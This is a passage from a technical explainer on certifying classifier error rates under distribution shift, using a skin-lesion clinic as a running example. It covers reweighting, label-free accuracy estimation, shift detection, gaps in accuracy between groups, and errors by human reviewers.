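| MSP and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

After the correction, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires at least 171 accepted images with no errors. MSP's threshold for 250 calibration images accepts about 71% of images, or around 177 of the 250, so a single error among them would have ruled it out. When labels are scarce, a score that ranks even a few errors among the most reliable images is therefore the first to fail. The 5,000 test images ranked most reliable included 8 errors under entropy and 34 under the three-part combination.

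The correction also makes the certificates conservative. At the 5% target, the predictions accepted using entropy had an observed error rate of only 2.05%. Testing fewer combinations would probably have certified more coverage.

These results come from one network, one training run and one simple distance measure. *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted data, so it doesn't show what happens to the certificates when the images change.

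### How a shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose a clinic has certified an error rate of at most 2%. Its threshold accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. New equipment then makes the classifier err more often, but the score distributions for right and wrong answers both stay the same, so failure AUROC does not change. The counts are per 1,000 images.

| | Wrong answers | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Error rate among accepted |
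|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| After | 200 | 720 | 40 | 5.3% |

The error rate among accepted predictions is now more than twice the certified limit.

No amount of held-out data from the old source can rule out failure after deployment. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves this by constructing two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature. If that feature is zero in all the old data, the models make identical predictions, so every test of those predictions gives the same result for both. If the feature becomes nonzero after deployment, one model can fail while the other keeps working. The proof does not show how common such pairs are.

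### Thresholds that allow for a shift

One repair is to reweight the held-out images so that they resemble the new ones. Each image gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ measure how common such an image is in the new and old data. Suppose a threshold accepted 900 sharp held-out images with 5 errors and 100 blurred ones with 7, an error rate of 1.2%. At a new site, half of the accepted images are blurred. Each blurred image then gets a weight of 5 and each sharp one a weight of 0.56, and the estimated error rate becomes 3.8%. The clinic can calculate this without a single new label.

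The estimate now relies mainly on the 100 blurred images. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones, so any bound becomes looser. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that reweighting restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Reweighting can't help with a kind of image that is missing from the held-out set, and it fails if blurred images at the new site are harder to classify than the held-out ones.

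*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests reweighting on a system that sorts users' requests by intent. The target was 90% precision, meaning that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. When 30% of requests fitted none of the known intents, precision at the old thresholds fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. Using estimated proportions gave higher coverage but lower precision.

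Another simulated shift left the requests unchanged but lowered the chance of a right answer. Reweighting didn't help, because it corrects for changes in the inputs and there were none. Recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% under a mild shift but cut coverage by about half. Under a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system rejected everything.

Another approach is to choose a score whose threshold transfers better between tasks. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this on language models that pick from a list of options. They certified thresholds for a 10% error rate on familiar tasks plus two others that stood in for a shift. They applied these thresholds to nine shifted test sets with three training runs each, for 27 tests in total.

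| Qwen3-0.6B | AURC | Coverage | Mean error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.229 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Learned score | 0.228 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |

The learned score combines MSP, entropy, the margin and the number of options. It ranks answers within each test set almost exactly as well as MSP, so the gain must come from where the threshold falls. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single MSP threshold can't work for tasks with very different numbers of options. This is plausible, since their test sets had from 2 to 77 options. On the larger Qwen3-4B, the difference was smaller, at 5 tests against 3.

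A simpler precaution, which certifies one threshold on the familiar tasks and another on the stand-in tasks and always uses the stricter of the two, did slightly better. It left 3 violations for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. On two of the shifted test sets, 30% to 60% of the answers in the smaller model's most confident 5% were wrong, so no threshold could have accepted many answers safely there.

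Rabanser and Papernot also list methods that adapt the classifier itself to new data, for example by recomputing its normalisation statistics. This may restore accuracy, but it changes the predictions and scores, so the clinic would have to certify the threshold again.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

Biopsy results may take weeks to arrive, so the clinic would like to estimate the current error rate from unlabelled images alone. This is easier than failure prediction in one respect, because it requires only the number of errors, not which predictions are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared several methods, including these three.

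| Method | Estimated error rate | What must hold on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | one minus the mean MSP | confidence matches accuracy on average |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of scores below a threshold $t$ | that share equals the error rate |
| Disagreement | how often two separately trained networks give different labels | they disagree as often as one of them errs |

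ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out images from the old source.
2. Choose $t$ so that the same share of those images has a score below $t$.
3. On the new images, report the share of scores below $t$ as the error rate.

Three of the eight lesions in the first section are misclassified, and three have scores below 0.80, so $t$ can be 0.80. If five of the next eight unlabelled lesions score below 0.80, the estimated error rate is 62.5%. The lesions below $t$ needn't be the misclassified ones. In the original eight, G is classified correctly but scores below $t$, and C is misclassified but scores above it, so they cancel out in the count. Average confidence would underestimate the error rate for the original lesions, since their mean MSP of 0.82 gives an estimate of 18% when the actual rate is 37.5%.

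The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data. ATC uses MSP as its score. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 belong to BREEDS.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and renditions | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
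| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, known subclasses | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subclasses | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but it was still off by 14 to 20 points on unseen subclasses. The skin-lesion classifier of Bungert and colleagues also failed worst on unseen subclasses, so a clinic would most need the estimate in the cases where it is least reliable.

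Garg and colleagues prove that no method can work for every shift. The difficulty is that the same unlabelled data can be compatible with different error rates. Suppose a classifier labels rough lesions malignant and smooth ones benign. In the old data, half of the lesions are malignant, and 90% of malignant and 30% of benign lesions are rough, so the error rate is 20%. In the new data, 84% of lesions are rough. There are at least two possible explanations:

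- Rough lesions have become more common, but each is as likely to be malignant as before (75%). The error rate is then 23%.
- Malignant lesions have become more common and now make up 90% of the total, but they look the same as before. The error rate is then 12%.

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so the clinic can choose between the two estimates only if it knows something about the cause, for instance that it has started taking referrals from a cancer ward.

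Later research still relies on assumptions, but different ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most estimators assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels, and it addresses cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions become biased under shift, so it adds evidence from a separate foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. This should help when the second model makes different mistakes, for the same reason a varied ensemble helps.

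*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method based on optimal transport, which measures how much one distribution must be shifted to match another. The optimal transport method uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference and was less sensitive to changes in the mix of predicted classes. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, which is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to check a 1% or 2% error limit.

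These tests also concern the error rate over all predictions. A clinic that refers doubtful images needs to know the error rate among the predictions it accepts. A few confident errors can double that rate without changing the overall rate much.

### Detecting that the data changed

A shift detector asks only whether the new images come from a different distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to do this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The best was to run old and new images through the classifier and compare the softmax outputs class by class. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

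$$Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$$

and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be chance, with a correction for testing several classes.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) adapts the error-rate guarantee to detect shifts by bounding coverage, the share of inputs accepted, instead of the error rate. If a threshold normally accepts 80% of images, the probability that it accepts 60 or fewer of the latest 100 without a shift is below 1 in 100,000. Measuring coverage requires no labels, and the detector doesn't need the old data after setup. On ImageNet, it generally detected shifts better than the statistical tests it was compared with and took far less computation.

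An alarm of this kind doesn't mean that the classifier is making more errors, since a new camera may change every image slightly and leave accuracy intact. Errors can also increase while the inputs stay the same, as in the shift Priye and colleagues studied. Their monitoring was slow to detect it, and after 2,000 probes it had detected a very mild shift only 11.3% of the time.

The choice of detector also matters. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each class occurred, a test on the counts of predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of the shifts, while confidence-based and feature-based detectors missed them.

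Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, then labeling the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the shift may be harmful. But these are the most unusual images, so the error rate on them may overstate the damage. A random sample of accepted predictions would give an unbiased estimate of their error rate, and the binomial bound would apply to it directly.

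### Gaps between groups

A guarantee that holds on average can be valid even when the classifier does badly for one group of patients. Rejection can make that group's results worse while improving the average, as in this made-up example.

| | All predictions: right / wrong | Accepted: right / wrong | Accuracy: all / accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90 / 10 | 80 / 2 | 90% / 98% |
| Smaller group | 10 / 10 | 4 / 7 | 50% / 36% |
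| Everyone | 100 / 20 | 84 / 9 | 83% / 90% |

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real data. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the label. In one set of chest X-rays, most patients with fluid around the lungs also have a chest tube, which treats the condition. A network can learn to look for the tube and miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

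Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but it lowered the worst group's accuracy on celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. On MultiNLI, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to MSP.

Confident errors can make a threshold lower a group's accuracy. The threshold removes the least confident predictions, whether right or wrong, and if a misleading cue makes most of the group's remaining predictions wrong, accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove that, for certain symmetric distributions of confidence, a higher threshold raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for those that start below. When they trained networks to do well on the worst-performing group, rejecting low-confidence predictions improved accuracy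 for every group. This training method requires knowing each training example's group, which hospitals may not have recorded.

A clinic could also certify each group separately, but this takes many more labels. Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted, labelled examples are needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence overall.

| Groups | True error rate | Examples needed per group |
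|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups requires fairly few extra labels per group, but a true error rate close to the limit requires a great many. Merging groups saves labels, but it can bring back the hidden gaps. When Priye and colleagues allowed merging only within related kinds of request, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average six of the 18 kinds had no certified predictions. For a clinic, this would mean referring every patient in some groups, which protects them from silent failures but may make them wait longer.

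### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer gets every referred case right. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, an ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells and the best single network missed 10. But the ensemble made no errors in its most confident 72.8% of predictions, while the single network made none in only its most confident 18.3%. Referring the ensemble's other 27.2% would send all 14 missed cells to a cytopathologist. The benefit depends on whether the cytopathologist catches them, and the paper notes that readers of these slides are inconsistent.

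If the system accepts a share $c$ of cases with selective risk $R$, and the reviewer is wrong on a share $h$ of the rest, the overall error rate is

$$cR + (1-c)h$$

Suppose the clinic accepts the classifier's answers on 800 of 1,000 images, 8 of which are wrong, and the doctor gets 10% of the other 200 wrong. That makes 28 errors, and the certificate covers only 8 of them. The doctor's error rate may also be higher than usual on referred images, since experts are also unsure about many of them.

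Reviewer errors also change the best threshold. If an error costs $C_{\text{err}}$ and the reviewer has a chance $h(x)$ of being wrong about image $x$, the clinic should accept the classifier's answer when

$$r(x) \leq \frac{C_{\text{ref}}}{C_{\text{err}}} + h(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the classifier's own failure probability. With an error ten times as costly as a referral and a perfect reviewer, the limit is 10%. If the reviewer would be wrong 15% of the time, it rises to 25%. Jones and colleagues cite methods that learn to refer the cases experts are more likely to get right. Training one for the skin clinic would require a record of the doctors' own answers on lesions that a biopsy later settled.
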